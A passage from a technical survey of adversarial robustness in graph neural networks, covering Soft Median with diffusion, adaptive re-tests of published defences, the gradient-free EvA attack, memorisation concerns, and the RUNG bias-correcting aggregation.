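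With four genuine and three hostile neighbours, x̄ is 1 and each hostile neighbour lies at distance 2. The result is 0.33 at T = 5, 0.82 at T = 1, and 0.97 at T = 0.5. A lower temperature removes more of the attacker's influence, but it also discards more of what genuine neighbours contribute when they differ. In the 2020 tests, robustness peaked at about T = 0.2 and fell below that, probably because the estimate then depended on a single input. The 2021 paper recommends starting from a high temperature and lowering it until robustness starts to fall or the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable.

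In a GCN, the inputs also have edge weights. Both designs multiply each sᵢ by its edge weight and rescale the result, and they also use these weights to compute the medoid or median. The guarantee then requires the genuine edges to have more than half of the total weight, however many there are, so GCN's degree weights affect robustness again. If each hostile neighbour weighs twice as much as a genuine one, as in the earlier example with low-degree hostile nodes, three insertions outweigh four genuine neighbours, and a weighted median fails at the same inserted edge as GCN's average.

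### Diffusion: more neighbours for the median

A median of four values is a poor estimate, and many papers have even fewer neighbours. Both designs therefore come with a preprocessing step called graph diffusion convolution, or GDC. Klicpera, Weißenberger and Günnemann (2019), in *Diffusion Improves Graph Learning*, proposed it as a way to smooth out noisy edges. It replaces the adjacency matrix with

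S = Σₖ α(1 − α)ᵏ Pᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on,

where P holds the probabilities of a random walker's next step. This is the walk with restarts behind APPNP. APPNP spreads finished class scores along it, whereas GDC uses it to build a new graph and then runs an ordinary model on that graph. The entry for nodes i and j is the share of walks from i that end at j. Nearly all entries are above zero, so GDC keeps only the largest ones for each node and renormalises them. The Soft Medoid and Soft Median experiments on Cora-ML kept 64 per node, with α = 0.15. The method assumes homophily, because it treats nodes a few steps away as if they were neighbours.

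These 64 neighbours still depend on the original edges, because every walk that leaves the target starts along one of its own edges. With four genuine neighbours and k false ones, at most 0.85k/(4 + k) of the weight can come through false edges, and this limit first exceeds one half at k = 6. Without diffusion, an attacker also needs six insertions to control the median if it counts the target's own value, so on this rough calculation GDC hardly changes the worst case.

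The benefit more likely comes from less uniform neighbourhoods. A single genuine neighbour from another class matters a lot among four neighbours and very little among 64. A false edge also brings in the false neighbour's own neighbours, and not all of them will push the prediction towards the attacker's preferred class.

The experiments suggest that the robust aggregation and the diffusion step (GDC) depend on each other. Geisler and colleagues found that GDC alone did little for robustness under their certificates, and that Soft Medoid without GDC helped mainly at nodes with many neighbours. According to *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Soft Median would lose much of its robustness without the diffusion.

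### The 2020 tests: certificates and transfer attacks

Geisler and colleagues relied mainly on certificates, which don't depend on the choice of attack. They used randomised smoothing, which adds and deletes edges at random many times and takes the model's most common prediction. If that prediction wins by a large enough margin, no change of up to a certain number of edges can overturn it. (Strictly, the certificate covers this smoothed classifier and not the original network, and it holds with high probability.)

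On Cora-ML, the correct predictions of a smoothed GCN were certified against 0.25 added edges on average. Soft Medoid with GDC raised this to 0.89 at T = 0.2, but clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 77.0%. On Citeseer, the average rose from 0.16 to 0.89, and clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. These gains are large in relative terms, but both averages remain below one edge. For deletions, the averages on Cora-ML were 5.37 edges for GCN and 6.31 for Soft Medoid, which fits the general finding that insertions do more damage. Jaccard-GCN and RGCN were certified against fewer added edges on Cora-ML than the undefended GCN.

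Soft Medoid also kept its accuracy better than the other defences when attacks changed many edges, but all of these were transfer attacks.

### The 2021 tests: attacking the defence directly

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* also started with transfer attacks. When PR-BCD changed 10% of Cora-ML's edges, Soft Median with GDC scored 75.2%, about the same as Soft Medoid (76.1%) and well above GCN (64.5%). Jaccard-GCN and RGCN stayed within about two points of GCN.

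The paper then reports direct attacks on Soft Median, a kind of test that was rare at the time. Mujkanovic and colleagues later categorised 49 defences and found that virtually none had faced an adaptive attack. Soft Median is differentiable, so the gradients used to train it can also guide an attack. The table shows each trained model's accuracy on Cora-ML, in per cent, under direct attack by PR-BCD, with the budget as a share of all edges.

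| Budget | GCN | GCN with GDC | Soft Median with GDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.2 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| 5% | 70.4 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| 10% | 63.5 | 64.5 | 69.0 |
| 25% | 47.8 | 53.2 | 61.5 |
| 50% | 30.9 | 45.7 | 56.4 |
| 100% | 14.1 | 40.0 | 52.3 |

At the 10% budget, the direct attack lowered Soft Median's accuracy by about six points more than the transfer attack had, and Soft Median's lead over GCN shrank from 10.7 points to 5.5. The lead grows with the budget, but at the largest budgets most of it comes from GDC. At the 100% budget, GDC alone accounts for 26 of the 38 points between GCN and Soft Median.

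An MLP scores around 60% in this set-up, which uses 20 labels per class. GCN falls below the MLP soon after the attack budget passes 10% of all edges, and Soft Median does so somewhere between 25% and 50%. Most attackers could not change as many as 25% of the edges, so in this test Soft Median stays above the MLP at the budgets that matter most.

A greedy direct attack related to PR-BCD was about as strong as PR-BCD against GCN but weaker against Soft Median, where it left accuracy at 74.9% with a 10% budget, nearly six points higher than PR-BCD did. This fits how a median works, since one false neighbour has little effect on it. The gradient for a single edge is therefore a poor guide to what several edges would do together, and an attack that commits to edges early can miss effective combinations. The accuracies under PR-BCD are also only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh,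 Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary attack that lowers accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack.

Direct global attacks were feasible only on small graphs, because they have to differentiate through the whole diffusion matrix. For larger graphs, the 2021 paper combined Soft Median with PPRGo, a model that uses precomputed random-walk weights and a single round of message passing, and attacked one target at a time. On a citation graph of 111 million papers, with a budget of 25% of the target's degree, the attack changed 92.5% of predictions for plain PPRGo and 32.5% with Soft Median. On Products, a graph of 2.4 million items, the rates at a 50% budget were 92.5% and 14.2%. (The paper's main text gives 1% for this last case, but its detailed results list about that figure only for DICE, a much weaker attack that picks edges at random.)

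The gain was smaller on Cora-ML. At a budget of 100% of the target's degree, the attack succeeded against 95.8% of targets for GCN, 58.3% for plain PPRGo and 41.7% for PPRGo with Soft Median, so most of the improvement came from changing the base model. The attack on PPRGo could change only edges arriving at the target, so a less restricted attack might have succeeded more often.

### Where a majority is not enough

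These results seem weaker than the breakdown point would suggest. With a budget of 100%, an attacker can make n changes to a target with n neighbours. Counting the target itself, there are n + 1 genuine inputs and at most n false ones. Deleting a genuine edge doesn't help the attacker, because it uses up a change that could have added a false one. If all the genuine inputs agreed and had equal weight, a median would survive every attack within this budget.

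But genuine neighbours often belong to different classes. If one of four neighbours already belongs to the class the attacker prefers, four insertions give that class five inputs against four, and the median flips at a budget of 100%. If two of the four do, two insertions are enough, which is a budget of 50%. At a low-degree node, one such neighbour is a large share of the inputs, so a few false edges can flip the median.

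As with the plain average, each deletion can replace the insertion of one false edge. In the four-neighbour example, two deletions and three insertions flip the median, just as five insertions do. Deletion is therefore most useful to an attacker who can find only a few suitable false neighbours or who wants to avoid a noticeable increase in the target's degree.

A high breakdown point rules out unlimited distortion, but a small error can still change a prediction if it moves the estimate across the boundary between two classes. An attacker who knows the temperature can exploit this by choosing neighbours that differ only moderately from the genuine ones. With genuine values of 1 and T = 0.5, a false neighbour of value −1 shifts Soft Median by about 0.009, while one of value 0.5 shifts it by 0.042, more than four times as far. These small shifts add up over several neighbours, and RUNG, a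 later defence, tries to correct this bias. In one test in the 2021 paper, with a quarter of the edges changed, Soft Median's error in the hidden representations was only 20% lower than that of GCN's weighted sum.

### Scores under restricted directed attacks

Hou and colleagues tested Soft Median in the same way as GNNGuard, Jaccard-GCN and RGCN, with an attacker who could not change the target's out-links. The scores below are for Soft Median without directional weighting, which they add in a separate model. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent under transfer attack, then under adaptive attack. The attack budget is given as a share of the target's degree.

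| Graph and model | Clean | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, MLP | 73.5 | 73.5 / 73.5 | 73.5 / 73.5 | 73.5 / 73.5 |
| Cora-ML, Soft Median | 91.5 | 86.0 / 83.0 | 75.0 / 73.0 | 48.5 / 47.5 |
| Citeseer, MLP | 49.0 | 49.0 / 49.0 | 49.0 / 49.0 | 49.0 / 49.0 |
| Citeseer, Soft Median | 61.5 | 56.0 / 56.0 | 34.5 / 35.0 | 26.5 / 26.0 |

Under adaptive attack on Cora-ML, Soft Median's accuracy is 9.5 points above the MLP's at the 25% budget, level with it at 50% and 26 points below it at 100%. On Citeseer, where papers have fewer neighbours, it is already 14 points below the MLP's at the 50% budget. Soft Median does much better than an undefended GCN throughout, and the GCN's accuracy on Citeseer falls to 4.5% at the 100% budget.

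Adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the defence, gained at most three points over transfer attacks against Soft Median, compared with up to 47 against GNNGuard on Cora-ML. Soft Median has no fixed similarity test that an informed attacker can satisfy. It fails mostly because of the number of false neighbours, which transfer attacks also add. Which defence looks better therefore depends on the type of attack used to evaluate them. On Cora-ML, GNNGuard scored higher than Soft Median at all three budgets under transfer attacks, by as much as 26.5 points, but Soft Median scored higher at all three under adaptive attacks, by 8 to 19.5 points.

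## Re-testing defences with attacks built to defeat them

Until 2023, nearly all the published evidence for graph defences came from transfer attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues then built a separate adaptive attack for each of seven well-known defences and measured how much of the reported robustness remained. A stronger attack followed in 2025, as did concerns that some models may look robust only because they have memorised the clean graph.

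### Choosing seven defences in advance

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by what they change. Some clean up the graph, some alter the training, and the rest alter the model itself, mostly by giving edges different weights. The researchers chose seven defences to test, one from almost every subcategory, preferring highly cited work with public code. They fixed the list before running any experiments and reported all seven results, so they could not have kept only the defences that failed.

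Four of the seven are Jaccard-GCN, RGCN, GNNGuard and Soft Median with GDC. The other three work differently:

- SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version before training.
- ProGNN learns a new adjacency matrix while it trains. It starts from the given graph and adjusts the edge weights so that the result stays close to the original, has few edges and mostly links nodes with similar features.
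- GRAND blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes, spreads the remaining features along the edges, and classifies the result with an MLP. It trains on several such versions at once and penalises disagreement between their predictions.

The study leaves out the ten of the 49 defences that use adversarial training, which means training a model on graphs that an attack has altered. An adaptive poisoning attack on such a model would have to differentiate through many simulated attacks, which takes a great deal of computation. The findings therefore provide little evidence about these defences.

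### Budgets, targets and tuning

The experiments tested each defence against local and global attacks, both as evasion and as poisoning, on Cora-ML and Citeseer. They used five random splits of the data, with 10% of nodes for training and 80% for testing. This version of Cora-ML has 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges. Global budgets went up to 15% of all edges, or 760 on Cora-ML.

For the local attacks, the researchers drew 120 target nodes per split, 20 from each of six groups with degrees of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 to 10, and 15 to 25. An attacker could change up to twice as many edges as the target's degree, which was enough to mislead the models on virtually every target. The number of changes needed to mislead a model grew roughly in proportion to the target's degree, so it is reasonable to compare targets by the number of changes as a share of degree. Contrary to a common belief, global attacks did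 not favour low-degree nodes.

The study ran several attacks at each budget and kept the lowest accuracy any of them produced. It also tried the altered graphs that had worked against the other defences, but these seldom lowered the accuracy further.

Many of the defences did poorly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned them to withstand adaptive attacks better without losing clean accuracy. They tuned the plain GCN in the same way, because a defence can easily look good beside an untuned baseline. Among other changes, the tuned GCN has 64 hidden units instead of 16. Tuning made GCN and most of the defences clearly more robust, but it did little for GNNGuard or for Soft Median on Cora-ML.

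The comparison with GCN probably still makes the defences look too robust relative to GCN. Each measured accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack. Many researchers have spent years refining attacks on GCN, so its bound is likely to be tighter than that of a defence that one team attacked for a few days or weeks.

### Building an attack in six steps

The paper also describes a general method for attacking a new defence:

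1. Work out whether the defence filters the graph, changes the training or changes the model.
2. Look for cheap ways in. An attacker can reuse edges from an attack on a similar model, or try every single edge flip around the target, keep the most damaging one and repeat. This brute-force search needs no gradients and was often the strongest local attack.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defence itself, starting with a quick one-step version and moving on to PGD. For poisoning, differentiate through the training, as Metattack does. The researchers combined this idea with PGD in a new attack, Meta-PGD, which often did better than Metattack.
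4. Repair the gradients. If part of the defence blocks them or makes them unstable, replace or remove that part while searching for edges, then restore it to measure the damage.
5. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack improves.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as the size and number of its steps.

Step 5 matters because the usual loss, cross-entropy, can reward changes that flip no predictions. For each node, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. With two classes, lowering that probability from 0.6 to 0.4 flips the prediction but adds only 0.41 to the loss. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 but changes no prediction, because the model already misclassifies the node. A global attack that maximises cross-entropy can thus waste much of its budget on misclassified nodes. The study mostly used losses based on the margin instead.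 One of them applies the tanh function to the margin. Tanh flattens out at both ends, so pushing a misclassified node further gains little.

Step 4 took the most ingenuity. Soft Median's limit of 64 neighbours per node leaves most candidate edges without a gradient, so the attack removes this limit during the search. With ProGNN, edges that worked against one trained copy often failed against a copy trained from a different random seed. The attackers therefore trained several copies and picked one at random at every PGD step, which produced edges that worked against all of them.

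### SVD-GCN: replacing the part that hides the gradients

SVD-GCN uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that measures its size. The defence keeps the r largest patterns and trains a GCN on their sum. Its designers had noticed that Nettack's edges mostly affect the small patterns, so discarding those should remove the attack.

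SVD-GCN stops Nettack, which uses its allowed changes on edges that the defence filters out. A direct gradient attack is also less effective, because a tiny change to the adjacency matrix can considerably alter the patterns SVD-GCN extracts from it and make the gradients unstable. These two failed attacks might make SVD-GCN seem robust.

Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided the unstable step with an approximation. If δA holds the attacker's changes and L(A) is the simplified version of A, they replaced

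L(A + δA) with L(A) + δA ∘ W,

where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The weight W estimates how much of each edge change gets through the filter:

Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ)/2, where P = Σₖ vₖvₖᵀ.

The vectors vₖ are the r main eigenvectors of the clean matrix. Pⱼⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 if these eigenvectors can represent a change at node j alone. Since L(A) and W depend only on the clean graph, the attacker computes them once and then has a smooth function of δA.

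A graph with two hubs, each joined to ten nodes that have no other edges, shows which new edges get through. Four patterns describe this graph exactly, and they give Pⱼⱼ = 1 for each hub and 0.1 for every other node. A new edge has a weight of 1 if it joins the two hubs, 0.55 if it joins one hub to an outer node of the other, and only 0.1 if it joins two outer nodes. The brute-force version of the attack skipped edges with weights below 0.2. An attacker should therefore link well-connected nodes, as the successful attacks on SVD-GCN did.

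With this change, altering 2% of Cora-ML's edges, or about 100, pushed SVD-GCN's accuracy below 24%. At a fixed budget in one of the global settings, its accuracy fell to 9%, below the roughly 14% expected from random guessing among seven classes. The first working version of the attack took three days.

Unusually, SVD-GCN's designers had tested an adaptive attack of their own. They took the edges that Nettack had chosen and modified the combined change so that its largest patterns matched those of the clean graph. This did much less damage than the original edges, even though it produced fractional edges throughout the matrix, which the usual rules forbid. An attack designed with a defence in mind can therefore still be far too weak to test it.

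The later results also undermine the defence's assumption that attacks mostly change small patterns. Effective attacks on a plain GCN can change the large patterns too, so the concentration in small patterns seems to be specific to certain attacks and easy for an attacker to avoid.

### A score that stops at the MLP baseline

A defence may do well at small budgets and badly at large ones, so Mujkanovic and colleagues summarised each curve of accuracy against attack budget with a single number. For local attacks, they used the area under the curve, since accuracy falls almost to zero within the tested budgets. Under global attacks, accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows, so there is no obvious budget at which to end the curve.

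Their solution was to stop where the model becomes no better than an MLP, because from that point on the defender would do better to discard the graph. If c(b) is the accuracy at budget b and a is the MLP's accuracy, the relative area under the curve, or RAUC, is

RAUC = ∫ (c(b) − a) db, taken from b = 0 to b₀,

where b₀ is the budget at which c(b) falls to a. The score is then rescaled so that an MLP gets 0% and a perfect classifier 100%.

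Suppose the MLP's accuracy is 60%. One model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to 60% at a budget of 10%, which gives an area of 100 before rescaling. A second model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 74% to 60% at a budget of 12%, which gives an area of 84. The second model withstands a larger attack before its accuracy drops to the MLP's, but it scores lower because its clean accuracy is six points below the first model's.

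The score counts only accuracy above the MLP's, so a moderate loss of accuracy can remove a large share of the score. If a model averages ten points above the MLP under a transfer attack and six points above it under an adaptive attack with the same budgets, its score falls by 40% while its average accuracy falls by four points.

### Which gains survived

Across the seven defences and four settings, adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with non-adaptive ones. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The average includes SVD-GCN, whose score fell below 0.02 in one global setting, so the typical defence lost somewhat less. But the non-adaptive global attacks were stronger than those in most earlier papers, because the study used the strongest of several attacks at each budget.

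Under global attack, almost half the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about level with it. Local attacks gave a similar picture, with most defences showing little or no gain. GRAND and Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers had reported. (The text of the 2023 paper calls the second of these "Soft-Medoid-GCN", but the model it tested was Soft Median with GDC.)

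Soft Median is the more informative case because its designers had already attacked it directly. The new attacks lowered its measured robustness further but did not remove all of its advantage. GRAND has no component meant to detect hostile edges. Unlike the other six defences, it uses an MLP where they use a GCN, but the study does not establish whether this explains its result.

The advantage also depended on the graph. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML, which was harder to defend against local attacks. Most of the defences had been developed on these two graphs, so their results could be worse on others. This is hard to check because few of them run on much larger graphs.

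Mujkanovic and colleagues found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, since the models with higher clean accuracy also had higher RAUC. This is partly because RAUC is the area under a curve, and the curve starts higher when clean accuracy is higher. A single design can still have the trade-off, as Soft Medoid did at low temperatures.

### Published graphs as a first check

Building a new attack takes time, so the researchers released the altered graphs that their attacks had produced, which anyone can use to test a new defence. If even one of these graphs wipes out the defence's advantage, the defence is not robust. The graphs made against ProGNN transfer especially well to other models.

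Passing the check proves much less, because each defence has its own weak points. In 15 of 16 cases across GCN and the seven defences, the most damaging attack in the study was one made for the model itself. Attacks on SVD-GCN link well-connected nodes, for instance, while those on GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft Median delete an unusual number of genuine edges. If SVD-GCN were new and the collection contained no graphs made against it, it would pass part of the test but still fail badly against an attack designed for it.

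### EvA: searching without gradients

Apart from the brute-force search, the strongest attacks in the re-test all used gradients. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small change to an edge, but a real attack adds or removes whole edges. A gradient also measures the effect of each edge on its own, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues found many pairs of edges on Cora-ML that move the loss in one direction when flipped separately and in the other when flipped together.

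Their attack, EvA, uses a genetic algorithm. Each candidate is a list of node pairs whose edges the attacker would flip, and the list's length is the budget. The attack starts with 1,024 random candidates and tests each by flipping the listed edges and measuring the model's accuracy. It then pairs strong candidates, combines parts of their lists into new ones and replaces a few entries at random. After 500 rounds, it keeps the best list. The attack needs only the model's predictions and the true labels, so hiding gradients gives no protection against it.

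A genetic attack from 2018 had failed to compete with gradient methods. EvA improves on it mainly by measuring accuracy directly instead of cross-entropy, which causes the same waste here as in gradient attacks. With 5% of edges changed, a basic version using cross-entropy left a GCN on Cora-ML at 78.9% accuracy, and switching to the accuracy objective lowered this to 54.0%. EvA also ensures that each random replacement touches an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly. This lowered accuracy by only one more point at this budget, but by six points at a 10% budget.

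The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a GCN on Cora-ML when attacked with EvA or with PR-BCD (the scalable version of PGD). The GCN's clean accuracy was 81.1%.

| Budget | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| 15% | 52.7 | 37.7 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 |

The gap is small at first but exceeds 13 points at a budget of 5%, compared with an average of about 11% across all experiments. Attacks on single nodes show why it grows. PR-BCD did better when only one edge could be changed, but EvA did better with two or more, where combinations of edges start to matter. With up to ten edges, PR-BCD failed on 16 targets in Cora-ML, while EvA failed on two.

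EvA's budgets are percentages of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, here a test set of 10% of the graph, whereas those in the 2023 re-test are percentages of all edges. On Cora-ML, EvA's 5% budget is roughly 76 edges, or one for every four attacked nodes. In the re-test, 5% was one edge for every eight test nodes, so the same percentage gives EvA about twice as many edges per attacked node.

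At a budget of about 5%, many models, including some designed or trained for robustness, performed worse than the MLP. Soft Median did so only at 20% (slightly over one edge per attacked node) or more. EvA damaged Soft Median significantly more than PR-BCD did. Since EvA does not use gradients, hidden gradients cannot explain why Soft Median withstands larger budgets than other models. A better search might still break it at a smaller budget, because adding the first few false neighbours does not improve EvA's score until a prediction changes.

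Results varied widely among other models. The attention-based GAT dropped to 9.4% at a 15% budget, while APPNP kept 44.8%. Adversarial training, the family of defences missing from the earlier re-test, helped a little. A GCN trained on graphs altered by PR-BCD scored 49.1% under EvA at a 10% budget, compared with 42.0% for an ordinary GCN.

A full EvA run tests about half a million altered graphs, and few real attackers could query a model that often. On the large ogbn-arxiv graph, the basic version was slightly weaker than PR-BCD at a 1% budget, but it became much stronger when the researchers split the attacked nodes into groups and handled one group at a time. EvA also does less damage when there is a limit on how many edges each node can gain. With a 10% budget, it reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 42.0% without such a limit, but only to 56.1% when no node's degree could grow by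 more than half.

### Models that remember the clean graph

Most tests on citation graphs use the transductive setting, in which the model trains on the whole graph, including the test nodes and their edges but not their labels. Gosch and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this makes evasion attacks easy to defeat, because a model could store the clean graph during training and use it at test time in place of the altered one. Its predictions would stay the same however many edges the attacker flipped, even though it had learned nothing about resisting an attack.

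Real models do not store the graph as explicitly, but training can have a similar effect. In self-training, for example, a model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and then trains on those predictions. It can learn to link a test node's features to the label it predicted on the clean graph. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that Gosch and colleagues found that, for this reason, both self-training and adversarial training gave a false impression of robustness.

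EvA's experiments use an inductive setting, in which the model trains on part of the graph and the test nodes join later, so the model cannot have memorised the test nodes' edges. The attack also concentrates on edges with at least one end at an attacked node, because a model could use memorised edges to undo a change between two training nodes.

Attack results seem to depend heavily on whether the test is transductive or inductive. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran three attacks, including EvA, against a GCN in a transductive version of the Cora-ML test. With a budget of 20%, the GCN kept at least 56% accuracy under each attack, and the three results were within 1.5 points of one another. In the inductive version, EvA reduced accuracy to 35.4%. The two experiments may differ in other ways, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

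The objection also applies to the evasion half of the 2023 re-test, in which models trained on the full clean graph. If anything, those results overstate robustness, so the objection does not help the defences that failed, but it casts some doubt on the gains that survived under evasion. It does not apply to the poisoning results, because those models trained on the altered graph and could not memorise the clean one.

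### Two papers from 2026

By 2026, the case for testing defences with adaptive attacks had been public for more than three years. The responses to it in two recent papers were very different, although two examples are too few to show what most researchers do.

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds new nodes to the graph and leaves message passing unchanged. A generative model learns from the attacked graph and produces artificial labelled nodes with edges to the real ones. Any classifier can then train on the enlarged graph. Most of the paper's tests apply a standard attack before the defence. The paper also tests an adaptive version of Metattack, in which the attacker knows the whole procedure and changes edges in the enlarged graph, including those of artificial nodes. A second adaptive version also follows gradients through the part of the generator that selects edges.

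The table shows results for SG-GSR, a robust graph neural network, alone and with RGDM. The budget is always 25% of the number of edges in the original graph. Polblogs is a graph of political blogs.

| Graph | Standard Metattack | Adaptive | Adaptive, through edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8 / 79.1 | 74.8 / 77.8 | 74.5 / 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 / 75.3 | 69.5 / 73.4 | 69.2 / 72.4 |
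| Polblogs | 87.8 / 88.8 | 84.7 / 87.6 | 84.4 / 86.6 |
| Pubmed | 87.2 / 88.6 | 84.9 / 87.2 | 84.6 / 86.3 |

RGDM helps in every case, and its advantage grows on all four graphs when the attack is designed around it. On Cora, the advantage rises from 1.3 points to 3.0 under the first adaptive attack. This is odd, because such an attack should shrink the advantage. One possible reason is that the attacker acts only after the generator has finished, so the artificial nodes apparently come from a clean graph. A more dangerous attacker would alter the original graph so that the generator learns to produce misleading nodes. The adaptive attack that follows gradients through edge selection comes closer to this, and it reduces RGDM's lead compared with the first adaptive attack. The tests also rely on a greedy attack at a single large budget. Wang and colleagues write that their results do not establish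 immunity to every adaptive attack.

*Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RTA, a model for graphs whose nodes carry text. RTA replaces each node's ordinary neighbours with the five other nodes that score highest on a mix of text similarity and closeness in the graph, and an MLP combines their representations. A language model produces these representations from each node's text and that of a few neighbours. Its instructions include a warning that some neighbours may be misleading.

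Li and colleagues tested robustness with a single attack, SGA, which changes edges at test time. Under this attack, RTA scored higher than all the other models, including several robust ones, on four graphs of Amazon products. The account of the experiment describes no change to SGA that would adapt it to RTA, so the result can't count as an adaptive test. The account also gives no budget, so the strength of the attack is unclear.

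RTA scored 79.3% under attack on History, a graph of history books, below the MLP baseline's 82.0%. On the other three graphs, RTA scored higher than the MLP, by 5.5 points on one and by about 19 points on each of the other two.

Closeness in the graph makes up half of the retrieval score, and the language model's input includes text from neighbours that an adaptive attacker can choose. The attacker could exploit both by adding a false edge to a node with similar text but a different class, much as similar-looking neighbours get past GNNGuard.

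## RUNG: correcting the bias that robust averages keep

Soft Median kept part of its advantage under adaptive attack, but its accuracy fell steadily as attackers added edges. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) traces this decline to a bias that Soft Median shares with several other defences. Each false edge moves the estimate a little, and the errors add up. The paper's model, RUNG, removes most of the bias by ignoring any edge whose two nodes differ by more than a threshold.

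### Message passing as energy minimisation

The argument starts from a different way of looking at message passing. Suppose node i begins with a representation fᵢ⁰, computed from its own features, and ends with fᵢ. An energy is a number that scores all the final representations together, with lower values being better:

E = Σ ρ(yᵢⱼ) + λ Σ ‖fᵢ − fᵢ⁰‖², where yᵢⱼ = ‖fᵢ/√dᵢ − fⱼ/√dⱼ‖.

The first sum, over edges, penalises differences between linked nodes after scaling by degree. The second, over nodes, penalises moving away from the starting point. The function ρ sets how the penalty grows with the difference, and λ balances the two sums.

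*A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising* (2020) connects standard models to this energy when the penalty is squared, ρ(y) = y². One GCN layer, without its trained weights and nonlinear function, is one gradient descent step on the first sum. Each APPNP step is a gradient descent step on both sums, with restart probability α = λ/(1 + λ).

The choice of ρ determines what kind of average a node takes. We can see this by fixing the neighbours at values xⱼ and ignoring degrees and the second sum. Minimising Σ (f − xⱼ)² gives the ordinary average, because each neighbour pulls on f with a force proportional to its distance from f. Minimising the absolute-value, or ℓ1, penalty Σ |f − xⱼ| gives the median, because every neighbour pulls equally hard and f settles where as many neighbours lie above it as below.

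### Elastic GNN

*Elastic Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) uses both penalties so that representations can vary smoothly within a cluster of similar nodes but still jump between clusters. A squared penalty alone discourages such jumps. Allowing them also makes the model more robust, since false edges tend to join different clusters.

An ℓ1 penalty has a kink at zero, so plain gradient descent works poorly. Elastic GNN instead stores a vector for each edge, representing the edge's pull on its two nodes. At each step it updates these vectors from the current differences between linked nodes and shortens any longer than a limit λ₁, so the ℓ1 part of an edge never pulls harder than λ₁, however different its two nodes are.

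In the 2021 tests, Metattack changed 15% of Cora's edges before training. GCN then scored 65.1%, the model with only the squared penalty scored 72.2%, and the model with both the squared and ℓ1 penalties scored 77.2%. More than half of the gain over GCN came without the ℓ1 penalty. On Citeseer, with 20% of edges changed, adding the ℓ1 penalty made almost no difference (64.7% against 64.9%). None of these attacks targeted Elastic GNN.

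Hou, Feng and colleagues could not find a clear way to attack Elastic GNN directly, so they used the altered graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had published. On these graphs, Elastic GNN did about as well as Soft Median and TWIRLS (another model with an ℓ1 penalty) did under adaptive attack. All three beat the other defences in the comparison but fell below the MLP as the attack budget grew. The similar results make sense if the models approximately solve nearly the same problem.

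### Why the error grows with every false edge

Limiting each edge's pull doesn't reduce it to zero. The earlier example didn't show this effect because all the genuine neighbours had the same value. In this one, the target has five genuine neighbours, with values 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.6, and the attacker adds false neighbours with value −1.

| False neighbours | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
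| 1 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.3 |

Each false neighbour moves the median half a place down the sorted list of values. Changing the false neighbours' values from −1 to −100 would not alter the first five rows, which is the protection that the breakdown point guarantees. But with four false neighbours and five genuine ones, the median has already fallen by more than half.

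Hou, Feng and colleagues illustrate the same drift with a two-dimensional simulation. They scatter genuine points around (0, 0) and outliers around (8, 8), with outliers making up 15%, 30% or 45% of the data. At these shares, the average should lie about 1.7, 3.4 and 5.1 from the centre of the genuine points. The ℓ1 estimate should be off by only about 0.3, 0.7 and 1.9, but its error grows faster than the share of outliers.

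They also measured the drift inside trained networks by comparing each node's combined representation on the clean and the attacked graph. The total squared difference rose with the attack budget for ℓ1 models and stayed close to zero for RUNG.

### A penalty that stops growing

RUNG replaces the ℓ1 penalty with the minimax concave penalty, or MCP, which statisticians had developed to reduce the same kind of bias in regression:

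ρ(y) = y − y²/(2γ) if y < γ, and ρ(y) = γ/2 if y ≥ γ.

This penalty is close to the ℓ1 penalty for small differences y, flattens out as y grows, and is constant beyond the threshold γ. The pull of an edge is the slope of its penalty, which is 1 − y/γ below the threshold and zero above it. Neighbours that differ by more than γ therefore have no influence, however many there are.

Suppose γ = 1.5 in the example and the estimate starts at 1, the target's own value. False neighbours of value −1 are then at a distance of 2, which exceeds γ, so they have no influence and the estimate stays at 1 however many the attacker adds.

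The starting point matters because this penalty can give the energy more than one local minimum. With four false neighbours, the total penalty is 4.33 at 1 but only 3.75 at −1, although genuine neighbours are still in the majority. The estimate stays at 1 only because it started there. In the simulation, which has no node features, the MCP estimate moves to the centre of the outliers once they exceed half of the data. A network can do better when a node's own features are informative, but a target whose features resemble another class may start near the wrong minimum and discard its genuine neighbours.

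### From the penalty to network layers

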